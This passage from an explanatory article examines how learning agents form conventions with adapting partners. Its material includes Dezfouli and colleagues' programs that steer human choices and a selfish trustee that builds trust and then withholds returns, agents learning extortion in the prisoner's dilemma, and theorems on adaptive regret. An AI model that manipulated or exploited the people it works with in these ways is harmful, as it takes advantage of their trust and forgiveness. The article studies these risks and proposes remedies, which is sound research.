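Forgetting helped pairs escape from lock-in when their interests agreed, but here it gives the agent more reason to exploit the person by insisting. A person who gives each round only 80 per cent of the weight of the next will switch after at most five mismatches, however long the pair has used B, so the agent gains by insisting if more than 10 rounds remain. With 30 rounds left, the agent gains by insisting with this forgetful person but not with the person in the table. The forgetful person then earns 25 points instead of 60. If the agent insisted with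 both, the forgetful person would lose less, because fewer rounds would go to mismatches.

### Taking turns instead

The two could also alternate between A and B. Each would then average 1.5 points per round, and the pair would lose no points to mismatches.

People have played a game with this structure called the Battle of the Exes, which *Modeling the Formation of Social Conventions from Embodied Real-Time Interactions* (Freire, Moulin-Frier and colleagues, 2020) describes in detail. Two people who have just broken up take their coffee break at the same time, and the neighbourhood has one great coffee shop and one average one. If they choose the same shop, neither enjoys the break. If they choose different shops, the great coffee is worth 2 points and the average coffee 1 in the low-stakes version. These are the payoffs of the example above with one player's options renamed. In the high-stakes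 version, the great coffee is worth 4 points.

The psychologists Hawkins and Goldstone had pairs play 60 rounds at low stakes or 50 at high stakes. Some players had to commit to a shop at the start of each round, while others steered an avatar and could react to each other on the way. Pairs who could react earned more of the available points and shared the better shop more evenly, at both stakes. At high stakes, these pairs also settled into more predictable patterns, while at low stakes they tended to decide anew each round who got the better shop.

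A pair that takes turns would score highly on all three measures. If the same person always got the great coffee, the pair would be just as efficient and predictable, but very unequal. The even shares and stable patterns at high stakes therefore fit turn-taking, though averages can't show how many pairs strictly alternated.

A partner that uses fictitious play can't take turns, because it counts how often the agent chose each option and ignores the order. If the agent in the example alternated, the partner would count an even split, choose B every time and match the agent in only half the rounds. An agent that trains with this partner learns that offering to take turns loses points.

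Freire and colleagues built a simulated player that could do better. Its reflexes steer it towards the shops and away from the other player. It also learns which shop to aim for based on whether it got the better one, got the worse one or tied in the last round. Remembering that result is enough for it to learn to take the average coffee after getting the good one. The simulated pairs reached human levels of efficiency and fairness.

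### From a simulated learner to a real one

An agent that exploits a simulated person very well may hardly be able to exploit a real one. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) measured how much of the advantage carries over to real people. In the main task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiley face if their choice had earned a reward. Before each choice, a program decided which squares would give a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the task, and it tried to get people to choose one particular square as often as possible.

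The researchers first trained a neural network on recordings of 484 people playing an ordinary version, to predict each person's next choice from the earlier ones. They froze this network and let the program practise on it, then tested the program on 157 new people. They made a second program the same way, using data from simulated players that learned by Q-learning, a simple rule for updating a running estimate of each option's reward.

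| Learner the program practised on | Learner it was up against in the test | Choices of the target square |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of people | The same imitation | 76.4% |
| Imitation of people | People | 70% |
| Imitation of people | Q-learners | 55.2% |
| Imitation of Q-learners | Q-learners | 73.4% |
| Imitation of Q-learners | Imitation of people | 58.1% |

Without any influence, people would presumably choose each square about half the time. The program built for Q-learners gained 23 percentage points over this level with Q-learners, but only 8 with the model that imitates people. Most of its success therefore came from exploiting habits of Q-learning that people don't share. Dezfouli and colleagues did not test this program on real people, so the 8 points are an estimate from that model.

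The program that practised against a network trained to imitate people kept about three quarters of its advantage against real people. Some of the loss may come from differences between the two groups of participants. Another likely reason is that the network learned from ordinary games, while the program created situations that seldom occur in those games. The network's predictions are unreliable in such situations, and a program searching for profitable ones will tend to find those where the predictions are wrong. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small to limit this problem. They also suggest retraining the network on data from people who have faced the program, and repeating this until the network's predictions match people's behaviour.

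### How the program steered people

Dezfouli and colleagues looked at some simulated games and found that the program's methods were simple. It rewarded the target square often at first, then only occasionally, which kept the learner coming back while using few rewards. It placed the other square's rewards in rounds when the learner was unlikely to choose it. If a learner tended to return to the target after one unrewarded try of the other square, the program put a reward on that other square right after each try, when the learner would miss it.

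A second experiment used the trust game, which is closer to a partnership. In each of ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units and can give some to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount given, and the trustee decides how much to return. The researchers trained a model of investors on 232 people who had played with a trustee that returned random shares. They then trained a selfish trustee to earn as much as possible from this model, and tested that trustee on 209 people.

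The selfish trustee returned large shares in the early rounds to build trust, cut them sharply later, and returned nothing in the last round. When an investor offered very little early on, it returned up to 75 per cent to encourage a larger offer. It earned significantly more from people than the random trustee did. Nobody programmed this strategy, which followed from the reward and an accurate enough model of how people respond to generosity.

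The same method also increased errors in a task where people press a key for one shape and hold back for another. The program moved the rare "hold back" shapes towards the end, which raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7 over 350 rounds. It received none of the person's responses, so an agent can exploit tendencies that people share without learning anything about the individual.

In *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*, Brockbank and Vul had people play 300 rounds of the ordinary, competitive game against one of eight programs, each of which exploited a different pattern in people's moves. People generally failed to outwit the programs, even with that many rounds to notice and change their habits.

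These experiments imply that when simulated people behave more like real ones, an agent can learn fewer exploits that work only in simulation, but any exploits that carry over will work better on real people.

### People who know they are teaching

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money, and the responder either accepts the offer or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (2023), Treiman, Ho and Kool had 213 people respond to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10. Half the offers supposedly came from other people and half from an AI. About half the participants learned that their answers would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and a picture of a webcam reminded them of this in every round.

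The people who thought they were training an AI rejected offers of $3 or less more often than the control group did (p = 0.01). Participants received 5 per cent of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer risked only 15 cents.

A second experiment, with over 330 people, tested whether participants rejected unfair offers for their own later benefit. Some learned that the AI they were training would face only other participants. They rejected unfair offers about as often as people training an AI they would face themselves, and both groups rejected them more often than the control group.

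*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the same main result, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants according to WashU, the researchers' university. It adds that the change persisted when people who had trained the AI returned for another session. Although the researchers told them that their answers would no longer be used, they still rejected more unfair offers than people who had never trained it.

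This behavior may not have been strategic. Kool suggests in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* that participants may have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without thinking about the consequences. The webcam picture could also have contributed by making people feel watched.

The best test so far suggests that people train AI by intuition rather than calculation. In three experiments in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), some participants trained an AI that would respond to proposals in a later session. Some of them would make proposals to that AI themselves. A calculating participant would accept low offers, because this pays now and teaches the AI to accept low offers later. People rejected them anyway. They behave differently when an AI learns from them, but their choices seem to reflect their sense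 of fairness more than a plan to profit from the AI.

An agent that treats such choices as ordinary behaviour will misjudge people. In the A-or-B game, someone who wants to teach the agent a fair division may hold out for B longer than they would with a partner who wasn't learning. If the agent estimates that person's adaptability from these rounds, it will conclude that they are stubborn, when they might have agreed at once to take turns. A developer who fits a simulated partner to recordings should therefore note what the recorded people knew about the agent's learning. None of these studies gave people feedback on how the AI was changing, so the results can't show how people would teach an agent that visibly responded.

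### Learning with the other's next step in mind

Researchers call it opponent shaping when a learner accounts for how its own behaviour will change what the other player learns. The best-known early method is LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. An ordinary learner adjusts its settings θ₁ to increase its reward V₁(θ₁, θ₂), and treats the other player's settings θ₂ as given. A LOLA learner increases

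V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),  where Δθ₂ = η ∇V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

Here Δθ₂ is the change the other player is about to make to θ₂. V₂ is that player's reward, ∇ gives the direction in which a small change in θ₂ would raise V₂ fastest, and η is the size of the step. Because Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, the learner can choose its behaviour based on both what the other player will learn from it and the reward it earns now.

The formula requires a known learning rule, and nobody can write down V₂ or η for a person. It also goes wrong when both players use it, because each wrongly assumes that the other is an ordinary learner.

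Later methods avoid the formula by letting one player learn slowly over a long stretch in which the other updates many times, so the slow learner discovers by trial and error how to influence the fast one. LILI, the robot method described earlier, similarly plans for reward over many rounds as its partner changes. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that agents don't need to be divided into slow and fast learners. Their agents adapt within a game by reading its history, as a language model does with its prompt, and change their weights only between games. Each agent therefore learns fast enough within a game for others to shape it, while its slower learning across games lets it shape them.

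### Extortion

Weis and colleagues use the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect in every round. Each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the other loses 1.

In 2012, Press and Dyson discovered a strategy for this game, called extortion, that makes a player's average payoff a fixed multiple of the other's. If the multiple is three and the partner always defects, both players get nothing. If the partner always cooperates, the partner gets about 0.43 points per round, while the extortioner gets about 1.29 by defecting in two rounds out of seven. A partner who adapts by looking for the best response therefore ends up cooperating and accepting the smaller share, even though full cooperation would give each player 1 point per round.

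*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), by Meulemans and colleagues, reports that agents trained to shape ordinary learners also learned something close to extortion. Extortion strategies closely matched what the agents had learned in 64 separate runs, but did not match randomly generated strategies. An agent can't influence an ordinary learner by always defecting, because it has to reward cooperation some of the time.

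Two extortioners with fixed strategies would get nothing from each other, because each can earn three times as much as the other only if both earn zero. If both are still learning, however, each one's strategy rewards the other for cooperating more. As both make small concessions, cooperation becomes more profitable, and they can end up cooperating fully.

### When shaping ends in cooperation and when in extortion

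Weis and colleagues tested this sequence one stage at a time. They first trained an agent against randomly generated programs whose chance of cooperating depended only on what both players had done in the previous round. The agent learned to identify which kind of program it faced and switch to the best response within a 100-round game. They then froze its weights and trained a new agent against it, and the new agent learned extortion. Finally, they paired two of these extortioners and let both keep learning.

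In the full version of the experiment, agents started without any of these stages. They played half their games with another learning agent and half with the random programs, without being told which type of partner they had.

| Training situation | Result |
|---|---|
| One agent learns between games, and its adapting partner has frozen weights | Extortion |
| Two extortioners train together | Cooperation with one training method; with a more standard one, some runs later fall back to defection |
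| Both agents learn, and both also meet the random programs | Cooperation with both training methods |
| Both agents learn, but meet only each other | Mutual defection |
| Both meet the random programs, but know from the start who they are playing | Mutual defection |

Extortion therefore seems to need one side that adapts but can't shape the other in return, while cooperation needs each side to put pressure on the other. The last two rows show why the random programs matter. An agent that never has to work out who its partner is doesn't learn to adapt within a game, so the other side can't shape it.

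NestRL trains its level-2 agent in a situation much like the one in the first row. This was harmless in the salad kitchen because both cooks were rewarded for the same delivery. If one cook earned more from tomato salads and the other from potato salads, the same procedure would give the level-2 agent a strong incentive to insist on the salad that earned it more.

However, the prisoner's dilemma is an imperfect guide to conventions, because a player can always gain in the current round by defecting, whereas nobody gains by abandoning a convention that their partner still follows. These experiments also involved no people. A person would play a few dozen rounds with the agent, while Weis and colleagues' agents pushed each other towards cooperation over many thousands of games.

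### Varied learning rules

Training with many different learning rules should help most with exploits that exist only in simulation. As Dezfouli and colleagues' comparison shows, a trick that works on one learner may gain little from another, so an agent that has to do well with several learns not to rely on it. Against a single frozen opponent, one of Weis and colleagues' agents earned about 1.25 points per round, more than it would have earned from full cooperation. Its irregular play suggested to the researchers that it had found a complicated attack on that particular network.

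Training with varied partners does not make an agent considerate. If all the partners eventually give in, the agent learns that insisting works on everyone. Part-way through training, Weis and colleagues' agents cooperated more with partners that pushed back, but mostly defected against programs that did not defect in return. An agent that treated people this way would take the most from those quickest to forgive.

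### Rewards that count the person's payoff

A more direct remedy is to change the agent's objective. Robot planners often assume that the two sides' interests differ. In the framework of Nikolaidis and colleagues, a robot that guides people maximises its own reward function, which may differ from theirs, on the grounds that it may have information they lack.

Suppose the agent in the A-or-B game values each of the person's points at w of its own. Insisting on A gains the agent R − 4n points and loses the person R + 2n, so it is worthwhile only if

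R > n(4 + 2w) / (1 − w)

| Weight on the person's points, w | Insisting pays if more than this many rounds remain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4n |
| 0.25 | 6n |
| 0.5 | 10n |
| 0.75 | 22n |
| 1 | Never |

A moderate weight only postpones the problem in a long partnership. Equal weight removes the incentive to switch, but it doesn't lead to turn-taking. If the pair starts on A, the agent will stay there forever, because alternating wouldn't raise the total above 3 points per round.

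The agent will share only if it is rewarded for evenness, and Dezfouli and colleagues tried such a reward in the trust game. Their fair trustee received no reward until the last round, when it lost points according to the gap between the two players' total earnings. Playing with 155 people, it left a smaller gap than either the selfish or the random trustee. It also repaid more, and people invested more as the game went on.

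But evenness alone is a poor goal too. In the trust game, if the investor hands over 5 of 20 units and gets nothing back, both players end up with 15. If the investor hands over all 20 and gets back half the tripled amount, both end up with 30. The fair trustee's reward is the same in either case. In the A-or-B game, two players who never match are equal because both earn nothing. A sensible reward would count the players' total as well as the gap between them, and a developer would still have to find out what the outcomes are worth to the person.

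### Partners that push back

A developer can also write a training partner with which the agent does best by sharing. In the A-or-B game, one such partner switches options after a match and repeats its last choice after a mismatch. An agent that takes turns with this partner earns 1.5 points per round. An agent that insists on A earns 2 points once and then nothing until it chooses B.

The rejections in Treiman and colleagues' experiments suggest that many people would resist in some form, at least when little money is at stake. Their data could help set how unequal a deal a simulated person will accept. A simulated partner fitted only to people who don't know that the agent is learning would probably refuse too rarely.

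If every test partner pushes back, though, an agent can pass by being fair only to partners who do. The tests also need partners who give in easily, like the forgetful person who switches after five mismatches. The developer has to look at what these partners earn, because the agent's own score will be highest when it has taken advantage of them.

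## Can one agent learn to cooperate with every adapting partner?

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, proved that in some simple games no agent can learn to cooperate with every adapting partner, even if all the partners forgive early mistakes. In these games, each player chooses one of several options in every round, and the agent knows the payoffs but not how its partner learns. Adding more learning rules to the training population therefore cannot produce an agent that works with every partner in these games.

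### Measuring what the agent missed

Adaptive regret is the gap between what the agent earned per round and what it would have earned with the best single strategy, had it used that strategy from the start. The partner would then have seen different behaviour and reacted differently, and the definition takes this into account:

adaptive regret = maxₑ V(e, φ) − V(π, φ)

Here π is the agent's strategy, φ is the partner's, and V is the agent's average points per round over an endless game. The alternatives e come from a list chosen in advance. In the games below, this list consists of strategies that always choose the same option.

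Suppose the agent chooses A or B, while the partner can choose A, B or a safe option. The table shows the agent's points.

| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B | Partner plays safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent chooses B | 0 | 2 | 1 |

An "A partner" chooses A until the agent chooses B, then plays safe for the rest of the game. A "B partner" chooses B until the agent chooses A, then does the same. An agent that knew which partner it had would earn 2 points every round. An agent that doesn't know may lose the partner's cooperation for good with its first choice. The best it can do is choose A or B by coin toss and keep to that choice. This earns 2 points per round half the time and 1 point per round the other half, an average of 1.5 with either partner. If the agent favours A, it does better with the A partner but worse with the B partner.

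An older measure, external regret, leaves out this loss because it treats the partner's choices as fixed. If an agent with an A partner opens with B, the partner plays safe from then on, and both options earn 1 point. External regret is therefore close to zero, but adaptive regret is 1 because an agent that always chose A would have earned 2.

Loftin and Oliehoek think it reasonable that someone might fall back on a safe option when a partner disappoints them at the start, though few people would hold a grudge forever over one round. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (2025) describes a more familiar version, in which the person permanently stops dealing with the AI.

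### Partners who can be judged quickly, and partners who can't

To rule out such grudges, Loftin and Oliehoek consider two conditions on the partner. One is flexibility, which means the agent can judge the partner within a bounded time. If the agent follows one strategy for s rounds, its average payoff over those rounds should differ from the long-run average by no more than c/sʳ in expectation, whatever happened earlier. Here c and r are constants, and r is above ¼. For example, if c is 1 and r is ½, the expected error after 100 rounds of one strategy is at most 0.1, whether the pair has just met or has already played 10,000 rounds.

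An open-ended partner must eventually forgive, but there is no limit on how long it can take. For each of the agent's alternatives, the long-run average must be the same after any history.

Fictitious play is open-ended but not flexible. Suppose the agent in the A-or-B game has chosen A for 1,000 rounds and wants to find out what B would earn. The partner's tally favours A until the agent has also chosen B 1,000 times, so the agent earns nothing in a 500-round test and B looks worthless. After 10,000 rounds on A, a 5,000-round test would be just as misleading. No fixed test length is long enough for every history. But if the agent stays with B, the partner always switches eventually, and the agent earns 2 points per round from then on. The mismatched rounds before the switch don't lower the average over an endless game, but they can make switching a bad idea when few rounds remain.

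Earlier algorithms can guarantee zero adaptive regret with flexible partners by testing each strategy for longer and longer periods. One of them also works if the time needed to judge the partner grows more slowly than the fourth root of the number of rounds played. The fourth root of 10,000 is only 10, so this allows far less time than fictitious play requires.

### The theorem

The theorem uses a matching game with N options, in which the agent earns 1 point if both players choose the same option and nothing otherwise. For any N of at least 3 and any way the agent might learn, there is an open-ended partner with whom

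adaptive regret ≥ ½ · ((N − 2)/N − δ)²

The table leaves out δ because it is a by-product of the proof and can be arbitrarily close to zero. The last column uses a stronger bound that appears in the proof before the final simplification.

| Options, N | Points per round if the partner chooses at random | Minimum regret, theorem | Minimum regret, stronger bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
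| 10 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

In the proof, the best single option always earns 1 point per round in the long run. With three options, the theorem still allows an agent to earn up to 0.94 points per round with its worst partner, which most developers would accept. With ten options, the limit is 0.68.

### How a partner can defeat any agent

The proof begins with agents that eventually settle on one option for good. The partner chooses at random among ten options until the agent has almost certainly settled. After that, it matches the agent if the agent is on one particular option, and otherwise keeps choosing at random. The partner's designer knows the agent's program and picks the option the agent is least likely to settle on. The partner's earlier random choices give no information about which option this is, so the agent has at most a one in ten chance of settling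 on it. On any other option, the agent earns 0.1 points per round, so its overall average is at most about 0.19.

An agent that never stops exploring avoids this problem but can fail in another way. Suppose it tries each option for 100 rounds, then each for 200, then each for 400. The partner chooses at random throughout each 100-round trial and would match the agent from round 101, but the agent switches options before then. The partner's delay grows with the length of the trials, so the agent averages 0.1 points per round forever, although it could have earned 1 per round by staying with any of the ten options.

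Even if the agent switches at random times, the partner can work out how long to wait until the agent has very probably switched. The partner makes the chance that the agent outlasts it smaller with every trial, so that these chances add up to almost zero over the whole game.

Agents can also leave it to chance whether they ever settle. The partner then uses whichever of the two traps makes the agent lose more. According to the stronger bound, an agent with ten options loses least if it explores forever with a probability of 44 per cent, and even then it loses 0.36 points per round.

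Loftin and Oliehoek also tried a more lenient measure, which compares what the agent earns with what each alternative could still earn after the worst possible start. This doesn't help, because a bad start with open-ended partners doesn't limit what can be earned later, so the two measures are equal.

### What this means for working with people

The theorem describes a worst case, in which the partner is designed once the agent is fixed, with full knowledge of the agent's program, and need not care about its own payoff. If the two shared the reward, the partner would lose as many points as the agent. A person might well want more proof of commitment from an agent that keeps changing its strategy, but would be unlikely to always demand a longer commitment than the agent's trial provides.

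The partner may be impossible to program. It can predict when the agent will switch by simulating it if the agent is certain to keep exploring, but the simulation may never finish if the agent might settle. The full theorem therefore needs partners that no computer could run. The paper leaves open whether some agent can succeed with every open-ended partner that a computer could run. However, most learning algorithms in the literature either always settle or always explore, and an ordinary program can defeat those.

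Agents can also do much better with less hostile partners. In ConventionPlay's matching game with eight equally good options, the agent earned 87 per cent of the maximum with its adapting test partners. With eight options, the theorem's worst partner would hold any agent to 72 per cent or less. The comparison is loose because ConventionPlay's games lasted only 20 rounds. A developer who promises that an agent will cooperate with any adapting partner has to specify which partners are excluded.

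### Which assumptions would be enough?

Researchers have proposed several ways to restrict which partners an agent must cooperate with. Fictitious play is a useful test case because it is simple and was not designed to defeat other agents.

| Assumption about the partner | Does fictitious play satisfy it? | Is there a guarantee for the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Short memory | No, it counts every past round equally | Yes, with further conditions on how the partner responds |
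| Rational adaptation | Only under a loose definition | Yes, under a stricter definition and with recordings of the partners |
| Ordered levels of reasoning | Roughly, at level 1 | Loftin and Oliehoek left this to future work |
| A known prior over learners | Yes, if the prior includes it | The agent learns to predict the partner, which may not be enough |

A partner that reacts only to the last m rounds can't keep lengthening its delay, and robot planners have used a similar assumption in the bounded-memory model. But in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024) show that short memory is not enough when each round has many steps. They use policy regret, which applies adaptive regret to the total over a set number of rounds, T. If the partner's memory is unlimited, this total can grow in proportion to T, so the average per round may never shrink. Even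 if the partner remembers only one round and never changes its response rule, its reactions to different strategies may be unrelated, and the agent may have to try a large share of its strategies. An agent that chooses between two actions in each of four situations, at each of five steps, has 2²⁰ strategies, or about a million.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore also assume that the partner responds similarly to similar strategies. Total regret then grows only with the square root of T, so playing four times as many rounds halves the average regret per round. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, reaches the same rate when the players see only part of the situation, and extends the approach to partners whose memory fades geometrically. A fictitious-play partner that gives each round 80 per cent of the weight of the next has such a memory. It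 probably doesn't qualify, though, because Arora's guarantee requires smooth responses and this partner switches abruptly between options when its tally changes slightly.

Arora's algorithm keeps one strategy for a long stretch and ignores the first m − 1 rounds of that stretch, while the partner is still adjusting. It ends the stretch early if the results don't match its predictions. This seems a sensible way to test a convention with a person too. The guarantee is harder to transfer to people, because the partners in both papers respond to the agent's whole strategy, as if the agent had announced it, but people see only its actions.

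Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that the partner adapts rationally, meaning that it uses the simplest strategy among those that do best given its beliefs about the agent. A partner who is sure that the agent will always choose A has no reason to prepare a punishment for B, since the partner earns just as much with the simpler strategy of always choosing A. They did not show that an agent could learn to cooperate with every such partner.

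*Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems* (Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek, 2023) defines partners by two requirements that don't depend on beliefs. Partners must be consistent, meaning they do nearly as well as the best single response to what the other player did, and compatible, meaning they reach an efficient outcome when paired with one another. A looser form of consistency only requires a partner to do about as well as fictitious play would have done.

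Such partners may still refuse to cooperate with newcomers. They could start every game with a secret sequence of choices and cooperate only with players who get it right. If the sequence lasts three rounds and each round has ten options, a newcomer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing it. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) turns this argument into a proof that the agent needs recordings of the partners playing with each other.

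But the agent can stop imitating them once it reaches a good arrangement, and then commit to a strategy for the remaining rounds. A consistent partner will either keep to the arrangement or switch to something better for itself. Loftin and colleagues measure success by the partner's payoff, so an agent can't succeed by exploiting the partner.

The number of recordings their guarantee requires grows with N^(2(k + 1)), where N is the number of options and k is the number of rounds to imitate. With two options, this factor is 4,096 for five rounds and about 4.4 trillion for twenty. Imitating only the opening rounds greatly reduces the data needed, but recording enough people to cover even five rounds would be expensive.

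The guarantee also requires partners to be both consistent and compatible. If they are consistent but not compatible, the recordings may contain only poor outcomes, and more recordings won't help. Partners who are compatible but not consistent may punish the agent permanently for a single slip. People may not be consistent in the strict sense the guarantee requires. For example, if money was all they cared about, the responders who turned down $3 out of $10 in Treiman and colleagues' experiments were not consistent in this sense.

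Knowing that a partner is consistent is also not enough to exploit it. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) shows that if an agent knows only this, and not the partner's payoffs, no algorithm always earns it as much as it could get by committing to its best strategy and having the partner respond. The agent can fail even when there are only two possibilities for those payoffs. It can succeed in some cases where it knows more about how the partner updates its choices. How long this takes also depends on the type of learner. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes a game in which the number of rounds needed to find the best commitment grows exponentially with the number of actions for one class of learners, but much more slowly for another.

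**Ordered levels of reasoning.** Loftin and Oliehoek also suggest assuming that a partner best-responds to players who reason less deeply than it does. This could exclude the theorem's partner, whose delays may not be a best response to any agent it could plausibly expect. NestRL trains its agents on the same idea, but its results are experimental and don't guarantee cooperation with every level-1 partner. Two such partners may expect different fixed strategies and so behave quite differently with the same agent.

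**A known prior.** An agent could instead start with a probability for every partner strategy it considers possible and update these probabilities as it plays. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) explains that such an agent learns to predict its partner if its prior gives the partner's actual strategy a probability above zero, a condition called the "grain of truth". This condition is hard to meet when both players learn this way, because each player's prior must include a strategy that depends on the other player's prior. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), each player's best strategy must belong to the class of strategies that the others consider possible.

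Leike and colleagues built a very large class of strategies that meets this requirement and includes every strategy a computer can run. Even so, an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward may never learn to act well in an unknown environment. Agents that instead pick one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and act on it approach an equilibrium, in which neither player can gain much by changing strategy alone. But a pair stuck in a poor convention is also in equilibrium, so the agents may not find a good one.

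A training population acts as a prior, whether or not the developer intends it to. If 90 per cent of the training partners in the unforgiving A-or-B game are A partners, the agent learns to open with A and averages 1.9 points per round with them. The same agent averages 1.1 with real people if only 10 per cent of them are A partners.
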